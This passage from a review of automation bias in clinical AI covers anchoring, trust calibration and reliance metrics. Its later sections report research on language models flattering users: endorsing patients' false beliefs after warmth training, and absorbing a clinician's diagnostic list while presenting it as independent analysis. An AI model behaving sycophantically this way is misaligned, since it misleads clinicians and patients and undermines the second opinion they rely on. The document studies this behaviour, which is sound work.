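The best evidence that attention falls with AI prompts comes from a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Ten readers from the English breast screening service examined 60 mammograms, once with AI prompts and once without. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI system failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, the readers also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

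This fits the idea that a reader searches less once the software has searched, but the study doesn't establish it. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. If software made people less attentive in general, their gaze should also have changed on the other mammograms. A radiologist who notices a suspicious shadow will look at it for longer, so failing to recognise a cancer may cause the short gaze, rather than the reverse. The study is also about omission, where the software marks nothing. Nobody tracked the eyes of Dratsch's radiologists or of the volunteers with the tissue samples, so the idea that a wrong label makes people look less carefully is still conjecture.

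Attention may stay lower after the software is gone. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres who began to use software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations they performed without AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. This resembles the lasting errors in the tissue experiments, but the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

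### Estimates that start from the software's

Rosbach and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on anchoring in medicine. Of their 28 experts, 25 were pathologists, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and much too high or too low on the rest.

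The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above the threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value.

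With the AI system, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the system. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 make up 7% of the assisted estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues call the automation bias rate. The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the smaller average error led to better decisions about which samples to test.

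Rosbach and colleagues infer from the low number of changes that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. To support that inference, one would need to know how often the pathologists initially disagreed with the system.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts an expert's final estimate from two numbers:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × (expert's own first estimate) + 0.44 × (AI estimate)

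If two experts had made the same first estimate and one then saw an AI figure 10 points higher, her final estimate would be 4.4 points higher on average. The experts thus gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44, almost as much as they gave their own first estimates. People usually give advice from other people a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In another study, general practitioners gave a weight of 0.54 to an algorithm that estimated cancer risk.

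The experts partly distinguished good advice from bad. They gave the system's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, but still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, even when they probably noticed that something was wrong.

Nobody repeated the task without the AI system, which weakens all of these figures. Pathologists vary in their estimates of the same image, so a second estimate would have differed from the first even without advice. If the first was far too high, the second would probably have been lower, and so closer to the truth and to any accurate advice. Some of the 0.74 may therefore reflect a second look at the image rather than the advice. Likewise, some of the 38 overturned judgements may have been estimates near 25% that crossed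 that mark by chance.

Time pressure had a modest effect, raising the weight of the AI estimate from 0.41 to 0.48, as one would expect if hurried people rely more on the information in front of them. The number of overturned correct judgements was 19 both with and without the time limit. These judgements ended up an average of 28 points from the truth with the limit and 19 points without it, but individual errors varied so much that 19 cases per group are too few to establish a difference. Outside medicine, one earlier experiment found more reliance under time pressure and another found less. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

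Reliance also varied with experience and confidence. Rosbach and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, for ignoring the system, to 1, for adopting its figure. They divided the experts into four bands of experience, and each step up was associated with 0.06 less reliance. This suggests that someone with more than 15 years in the field would score 0.18 lower than someone with less than five, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the system slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. This confidence may have led them to rely on the system, or it may have come from seeing that their answer now agreed with the system's.

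The analysis shows that experienced pathologists moved less towards the system's figure in general, but not that they were better at recognising when the figure was wrong.

### Whether checking is worth the trouble

Someone who suspects an error still has to decide whether to look into it. A person who weighed this up exactly would check the advice if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong on this case, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. The inequality explains why people might check a good system less. As the system improves, p falls, and at some point the check is no longer worth its cost. From then on, the user misses all of the system's remaining mistakes.

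It also shows how a sensible person can miss a systematic error. In the tissue experiment, a sixth of the 60 labels were wrong, including every label on samples with 40% dark cells. Someone who sets p, the chance that a label is wrong, to one sixth for every sample will check those samples too rarely.

Liu and colleagues report that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, as the inequality predicts for a high c or a low d. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI assistance has raised detection in mammography and colonoscopy but has not improved physicians' reasoning about complicated cases. A physician can check a mark on an image in a moment, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it.

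The effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, though. The volunteers with the tissue samples could see the cells and knew the rule, so another look would have taken almost no effort, yet they often followed the wrong label. Either they did not consider checking, or they checked and trusted the label over what they saw.

### Whether responsibility feels shared

The explanation with the weakest support is that people feel less responsible when a machine has given an opinion. The most recent study to invoke it is a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. The cases described the images in words, so the residents did not interpret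 mammograms. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a correct estimate and one with an estimate that was far off, and each resident saw one of the two at random. The residents then chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine appointment.

| Residents | Decision | Right with a right estimate | Right with a wrong estimate |
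|---|---|---|---|
| years 1 to 3 | category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| years 1 to 3 | next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| years 4 and 5 | category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| years 4 and 5 | next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates had almost no effect on the advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The junior residents did much worse when the estimate was wrong. When the patient had cancer, they chose the right next step in 92% of cases with a right estimate and in 48% with a wrong one. They did trust the wrong estimates somewhat less. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 4 for the right estimates and 3 for the wrong ones, compared with 5 and 1 among the advanced residents.

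Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that wrong estimates of cancer risk harmed residents' recommendations for the next step more than their categorisation of lesions. They suggest that residents can recognise what a lesion is and still delegate responsibility for what to do about it, but they did not ask the residents how responsible they felt. A simpler explanation is that a resident who thinks a lesion is benign but reads that the risk of cancer is 70% may reasonably recommend a biopsy to be safe.

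The main evidence for the suggestion also conflicts with the paper's own totals. The paper reports that residents who had picked the right category despite a wrong estimate still followed the estimate on the next step in 19.4% of cases, about 18 of 93. It reports the opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right next step, in only 4.3% of evaluations. But residents given wrong estimates chose the right next step 101 times, and the first figure leaves at most 75 cases in which they also chose the right category. At least 26 of the 150 evaluations (17%) therefore had the supposedly rare mismatch, compared with about 18 that had the other.

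There is better evidence that responsibility matters when someone else imposes it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a laboratory task made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quotes Dratsch, discussing his own study, as also suggesting that users who feel accountable for their decisions will be less prone to automation bias. This supports holding people to account, but the experiments described here do not show whether the mere presence of an AI opinion makes a doctor feel less accountable.

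### Advice from language models

In the breast imaging simulation, the advice was a number and a sentence, but a language model can give a page of reasons. Qazi and colleagues studied advice from a language model in a randomised trial with 44 physicians, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. As Sánchez describes it, the physicians worked through six written cases and were free to consult the model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other group the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately than those who did not.

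All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI beforehand, so the course did not fully protect them from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The physicians were also free to ignore the model, which makes the result more telling than one from an experiment where the advice is always on the screen.

A trial with spoken consultations shows why it is hard to tell how much of an error is due to the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each conversation and listed likely diagnoses, but the doctors could see the list in only some of the consultations. The doctors' three suggested diagnoses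 included the right one 74.6% of the time when they could see the list and 62.3% of the time when they could not.

When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see its list, and in 38.8% if not. The second figure suggests that many of the matches were not copying. One likely reason for these shared mistakes is that the assistant had only the information from the conversation, so if the doctor failed to ask about a symptom, neither had that information. From these rates, seeing the list would have led about 28% of the doctors who would not have made the assistant's mistake on their own to make it ((55.8 − 38.8) / (100 − 38.8)). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero or well above 28%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes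 the assistant.

Many people suspect that fluent text draws more deference than a plain label, because a confident, well-written explanation sounds knowledgeable. Liu and colleagues warn that language models produce false medical statements in fluent prose and express high confidence whether or not they are right. Sánchez considers the suspicion plausible but found no direct test of it in the studies he reviewed. The follow rate was at most 41% for junior residents in the breast imaging simulation and at most 75% for the inexperienced radiologists in the other experiment, who saw only a category. But the two experiments differ in their tasks, readers and presentation of cases, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of fluency.

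A proper test would randomly assign physicians to see the same wrong diagnosis as a label, as brief notes with reasons, or as a polished paragraph with the same reasons. The notes are needed because the reasons themselves could persuade a physician, or could expose the mistake, for example by citing a symptom that the patient doesn't have. Only the difference between the notes and the paragraph would show the effect of fluency. In Adam and colleagues' crisis hotline experiment, a recommendation influenced people more than a flag from the same model, which shows that wording can matter, but both were short and neither gave reasons.

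### People who ignore good advice

Several studies found that people gave AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays and compared the radiologists' revised probabilities with those calculated using Bayes' theorem. The predictions did not consistently improve the diagnoses, in part because the radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight relative to their own.

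The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the system predicts it because of the same shadow. Its agreement should make her only slightly more certain, but she may react as though a second test had confirmed her reading. A person who gives the AI too little weight when it disagrees can therefore still become too confident when it agrees.

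Physicians can also fail to use good advice from language models. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some asked the model poor questions and that others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

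Individual differences are large and hard to predict. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Some improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. This is compatible with the experiments in which experience protected people, because those experiments tested responses to wrong advice, whereas this study measured the overall effect of assistance. An experienced radiologist who is slow to change her mind will avoid some of the system's mistakes but also miss some of its corrections, so her overall benefit could be large, small or negative.

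People may turn against a system after they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose whether to bet on the algorithm or on a human. Those who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. This reaction does not really protect people from wrong advice, because those who abandon a system reject its correct answers along with its mistakes. It also depends on learning that the system was wrong. The participants could compare the forecasts with the outcomes, but a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer, or may never find out.

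### How the same person can do both

People can underuse advice and follow it into errors without changing their behaviour at all. Consider an invented pathologist whose own estimates of tumour content are typically off by 15 percentage points. Her software is typically off by 5 points on ordinary slides and by 40 points on one unusual kind. She always takes the average of the two figures. If her errors are independent of the software's, her typical error is

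√((1 − w)²h² + w²a²)

where h is her own typical error, a is the software's, and w is the weight that she gives it, in this case 0.5. The best possible weight is h² / (h² + a²).

| Slides | Error alone | Error with weight 0.5 | Best weight | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 15 | 8 | 0.90 | 5 |
| unusual | 15 | 21 | 0.12 | 14 |

She gives the software too little weight on ordinary slides, so she gets only part of the possible benefit, and too much weight on unusual ones, where she does worse than she would alone. A researcher who tested her mainly on ordinary slides would conclude that she neglects the software's advice, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their radiologists. If the researcher deliberately planted wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, the conclusion would be that she trusts the software blindly.

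Real people do adjust somewhat how much weight they give advice. Rosbach and colleagues' experts gave less weight to bad advice than to good, even if part of that difference comes from the repeated estimates. How well people can adjust seems to depend on what evidence they have besides the advice. The advanced residents had a written description of the findings and knew what those findings meant, so a wrong risk estimate plainly contradicted the description. Their follow rate was at most 2%. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had to judge the images themselves, and their follow rate was at most 45%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks and suggestions.

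A sceptical doctor who can't tell which suggestions are wrong can only give all of them less weight. In the invented example, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the pathologist's error on the unusual slides from 21 points to 14, about the best she could do. But it would also raise her error on the ordinary slides from 8 points to 12.

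## Trust calibration: matching reliance to the reliability of the advice

The invented pathologist would have done best by giving the software a weight of 0.90 on ordinary slides and 0.12 on unusual ones. To do that, she has to know how reliable the software is on each slide. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the possible benefit.

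Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. A radiologist may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it but use it because her hospital requires it. Trusting people can also be vigilant. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% among those who scored low. Lee and See raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, concludes that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

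### Measures of reliance

The weight of advice, defined earlier, suits numerical estimates. It is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. For choices between classes, many researchers use two rates from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. The rates include only the cases on which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

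relative AI reliance = justified reliance on the advice / (justified reliance on the advice + underreliance)

relative self-reliance = justified self-reliance / (justified self-reliance + overreliance)

Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong, so it equals 1 minus the follow rate.

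*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of disagreements in which a person changes to the system's answer. Two people can have the same switch fraction even if one is much better at judging when to switch. Suppose two pathologists each disagree with the software on 100 slides, and the software is right on 70 of them. Both switch on 70 slides, so both have a switch fraction of 70%. The first switches on exactly the 70 where the software is right, so her rates of switching when it is right and keeping her own answer when it is wrong are both 1. The second switches regardless of whether the software is right, on 49 of the 70 slides where it is and 21 of the 30 where it isn't. Her rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and she ends up wrong on 42 slides.

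If someone follows right and wrong advice equally often, their rate of following right advice and their rate of rejecting wrong advice add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 shows that a person can tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes between the loss caused by following a system too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell when to follow it. The second pathologist follows the software exactly as often as she should, so all 42 of her errors come from misjudging which slides to follow it on.

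People can also become more accurate without distinguishing good advice from bad. If a doctor who is right on 80% of cases copies every answer of a system that is right on 95%, her accuracy rises to 95%, even though her relative self-reliance is 0. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse reliance with decision quality.

Both rates are hard to measure in a hospital. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, and 20 used lay participants. A radiologist whose screen shows the software's marks from the start never records an unaided answer, and having to record one first might change how she treats the marks.

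### When to defer in a two-way choice

Suppose a pathologist and an AI system each call a sample positive or negative. The system is right with probability a, she is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the system is right and she is wrong is a(1 − h), and the chance of the reverse is h(1 − a). When they disagree, the system is therefore right with probability

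a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table uses a = 0.83, the accuracy of the labels in the second tissue experiment. People working alone in that experiment were right on 94% of the samples that the system mislabelled. The 70% accuracy is an invented figure for a harder task.

| | Person right on 94% | Person right on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 21% | 37% |
| System right when they disagree | 24% | 68% |
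| Both right when they agree | 99% | 92% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best rule in a disagreement is to side with whichever is more accurate, the person (h) or the label (a). Someone who is 94% accurate should always keep her own answer, because the label has only a 24% chance of being right when they disagree. If she were 70% accurate, she should always defer.

This rule holds even if the errors are not independent, though cases that are hard for everyone change the 68% figure. Let b be the chance that both are right. The system alone is then right with probability a − b, and the person alone with probability h − b, so whichever is more accurate overall is also more often right when they disagree.

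The right decision can change when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Suppose half of all samples are positive, and both the system and the pathologist are as accurate on positive samples as on negative ones. If the system calls a sample positive and the pathologist, who is right 94% of the time, thinks it is negative, there is still a 24% chance that it is positive. She should treat the sample as positive or order another test if missing the disease is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. If the disease is rarer, the positive label should be given less weight.

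He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) similarly define appropriate reliance as relying on a system when it is more accurate than people. By that standard, a doctor who is right 70% of the time relies appropriately by deferring to a system that is right 83% of the time, even if the system turns out to be wrong about this patient. Schemmer and colleagues' measures count deferring to that wrong advice as overreliance. Their rates help measure how much harm wrong advice does, but would be unfair for grading a doctor who could not have recognised the error.

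Knowing how accurate the person and the system each are is not enough to make the pair more accurate than the better of the two. If the person in the second column always defers to the system, she is right on 83% of the samples, as often as the system alone. To do better, she has to know something about the individual case.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

In the tissue experiment, the 83% figure is an average over six classes of sample. Both a and the result of the formula are 0 for the class with 40% dark cells and 1 for the other five. A person who knows the exact average error rate can therefore still follow every wrong label.

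Suppose someone who is right on 70% of samples in each class keeps her own answer on samples with 40% dark cells and defers on all the others. Her overall accuracy is then

(5 × 1 + 1 × 0.70) / 6 = 0.95

compared with 0.83 if she always defers. Lee and See call this functional specificity, which means that trust reflects the capabilities of a system's particular functions and not just those of the system as a whole. They also describe temporal specificity, where trust changes as the system's capability does. A radiologist might need it after her hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images.

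Learning a system's weak spots from experience takes a long time. Suppose an unusual kind of slide makes up 2% of a pathologist's work, and her software gets half of those slides wrong. These errors affect 1% of all her slides, so she needs confirmed results for about 300 slides to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of them. A single error could be random, so she would have to see several to recognise a pattern.

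### How people come to trust a system

People usually form an opinion of a system long before they have much evidence about it. They may start out well disposed towards it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people across various estimation and forecasting tasks. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, cite studies in which people who saw a system fail at the start were less inclined to follow it. This is not necessarily an improvement, since *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a poor first impression among the conditions that made people's reliance less appropriate.

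A good first impression can mislead in the other direction. In the first tissue experiment and in Dratsch's mammography study, the first ten suggestions were all right. Given that record, a standard estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. This is reasonable for samples like the first ten, but in the tissue experiment those ten included none of the kind that the system always got wrong.

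Later feedback may not correct a doctor's impression of how reliable the software is, because doctors get more feedback about some errors than about others. If the software and a radiologist both call a mammogram suspicious, a biopsy soon shows whether they were right. If both call it normal, there is no biopsy, and a missed cancer may be discovered years later at another hospital, or never. The radiologist will learn more about the software's false alarms than about its misses, so she is likely to trust its negative results too much.

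If a hospital tells its doctors how accurate a system is, they may rely on it less, but a single figure gives them no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which some people learned that a system had 80% accuracy and others that it had a 20% error rate. Both groups trusted the system less and were less likely to accept its recommendations than people who learned nothing about its performance. Perhaps people who are told nothing assume that a system is nearly always right, or perhaps any figure reminds people that it can be wrong.

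### Stated confidence and fluent wording

A confidence figure for each case could be more useful, provided that it is lower when the system is wrong. Researchers test confidence figures in two ways. To measure calibration error, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

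Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If the tissue system had displayed "83%" beside every label, its calibration error would have been almost zero, but its AUC would have been 0.5, because an identical figure on every label would not have helped anyone find the wrong ones.

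*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' confidence typically separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is well above chance, but too low to filter out errors without also losing many correct answers. In an example from the paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

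Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users' judgements separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones much less well than the model's internal confidence did. They gave 122 people from the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Depending on the group, the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models, whereas the AUC for users' estimates was only 0.59 or 0.60. Users also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

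In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the models said they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. People were less confident in an answer when the model expressed doubt, so they understood the wording. But longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with none). This result concerns only length, which is one part of what makes a text seem knowledgeable.

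Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers selected these judgements after people had made them, so they did not test a model that adjusted its wording to its confidence as people used it.

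Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve when the model's wording matched its confidence. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know what to replace it with. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful has more options, such as examining the patient again or ordering a test. The models in these experiments are also several generations old, and newer ones may express their confidence differently.

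There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians benefit from seeing a system's uncertainty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which showing uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, but the participants were lay people predicting incomes. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. The score measured how likely the disease was, not how far to trust the model, but a doctor could easily read a very high score as certainty. The scores did not protect the clinicians from the biased models. This is to be expected, because a model that has learned to associate old age with pneumonia will give older patients high pneumonia scores, and those scores do not reveal the bias that produced them.

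### Why sycophancy spoils calibration

A doctor who rarely finds out whether a model was right may judge it by how often it agrees with her. This makes some sense if the model's errors are independent of hers and she is right more often than not, because a more accurate model will then agree with her more often. A sycophantic model can agree with her more often while becoming less accurate.

Suppose the pathologist is right on 70% of samples, and a model would be right on 83% if it did not know her opinion. The model repeats her answer on some share of the samples and judges the rest independently.

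| Share of samples on which the model repeats her answer | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with her | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| Model is right | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Both right when they agree | 92% | 78% | 70% |

If she judges the model by how often it agrees with her, she will trust it most when it is least accurate and overestimate how strongly its agreement supports her answer. The independent model's agreement raises the chance that she is right from 70% to 92%, while agreement from a model that always repeats her answer leaves it at 70%. When the model in the middle column contradicts her, it is right 68% of the time, the same as the independent model, but it contradicts her only half as often.

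Someone who judges 70% of samples correctly should be suspicious if a model agrees with her more often than that. They can both be right on at most 70% of the samples, so if they agree on 82%, they must be making the same mistake on at least 12%. A perfect adviser would disagree with her on 30%. But she can recognise the excess agreement only if she knows how often she is wrong.

Agreement can also make people more confident without changing their answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that the closer advice was to people's initial opinion, the more confident they became in their final one, and that this could happen even when they gave the advice no weight. The finding is about advice in general, not sycophantic models. A doctor who becomes more confident after hearing her own opinion repeated is counting it twice. *Receiving Other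 People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people already tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's.

People may also trust a system because its manner suits them. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users tended to like software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". Neither phrase is evidence that the advice is right. Similarly, people can give high trust ratings to a system that agrees with them, whether or not they rely on it appropriately.

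The usual measures of reliance do not detect when advice confirms a person's mistake. The weight of advice is undefined when the advice is identical to the person's first estimate, because its denominator is zero. Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice are both wrong. A doctor could therefore score perfectly on both rates by handling every disagreement well, even if the model confirmed all her other mistakes.

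## How language models adopt the view of the clinician or patient

The invented pathologist trusted her model too much because it often repeated her own answer. Real language models also move towards their users' views, and how far they move depends on how their developers trained them, what the user says and who the user claims to be.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the preference model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of the side effects by Sharma and colleagues, among other work, for the finding that preference models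 reward agreement with the user.

Even a slight preference among the raters can have a large effect. Suppose that they prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects him with probability p. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Take a model that agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time, raters who prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, and a β of 0.2. The odds rise by a factor of 7.6, and the model now agrees 46% of the time. If the raters preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training would reduce agreement from 10% to about 1%. The result therefore depends on whether raters notice the mistake, which is difficult in medicine.

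Training a model to sound friendly can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared five language models with versions retrained to give warmer answers. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, according to a summary of the study (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). The Oxford Internet Institute's web page with the same title as the paper (2026) gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a myth, but a warm one may call it an interesting response.

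*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that the training increased errors about twice as much when the question included the user's belief. This suggests that warmth did not simply make the models worse at everything. A hospital that tests a model and then gives it a kinder tone for anxious patients would therefore have to test it again.

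### A clinician's opinion is also evidence

A model that hears a doctor's opinion should often change its answer. Take the breathless patient from the first example of sycophancy. Suppose that a model, before it hears any opinion, puts the chance of a clot in the lung at 70% and the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The doctor then says that she suspects pneumonia. According to Bayes' theorem,

ratio of pneumonia to clot afterwards = ratio before × L

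Here L is how many times more often such a doctor would suspect pneumonia in a patient who has it than in a patient who has a clot. If she would suspect it in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those with a clot, L is 3 and the ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.86, so the clot should narrowly remain the leading diagnosis. If she would instead suspect pneumonia in only 10% of patients with a clot, L is 6, the ratio rises to 1.7, and the model should put pneumonia first. Any shift in the model's judgement beyond what L supports is sycophancy.

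L is larger if the doctor has examined the patient and smaller if she has only read the same notes as the model. If she only repeats what she has already said, L is 1, and the model should not shift any further toward her view.

This makes many experiments harder to interpret. Researchers often give a model only wrong opinions, whereas real doctors are often right. A model that gave each doctor's opinion the weight it deserves would still lose accuracy in such an experiment. Evidence of sycophancy is better when L is clearly close to 1, as when an opinion is merely repeated or concerns a disease that does not exist. Researchers can also compare how a model responds to right and wrong opinions.

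Even when a model correctly adjusts its answer to account for a doctor's view, this is a drawback if she wants an independent second opinion, because the answer then includes her view.

### What a clinician's list does to the model's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how models respond to a clinician's suggestions. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Variants of the same model differed in how much reasoning they wrote before answering. Each variant worked on each case 20 times, first alone and then after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. One list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. The other imitated an inexperienced clinician, leaving out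 the right diagnosis and proposing next steps that could delay the right tests or harm the patient. The researchers instructed the models to carry out their own analysis.

Lopez and colleagues measured "content steering", in which a model includes more of a clinician's content than it would have produced alone. The model's diagnoses shared at least three items with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs when the model hadn't seen the list, and in 93.5% when it had. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The model presents the result as its own analysis, so a doctor can't easily tell which items came from her.

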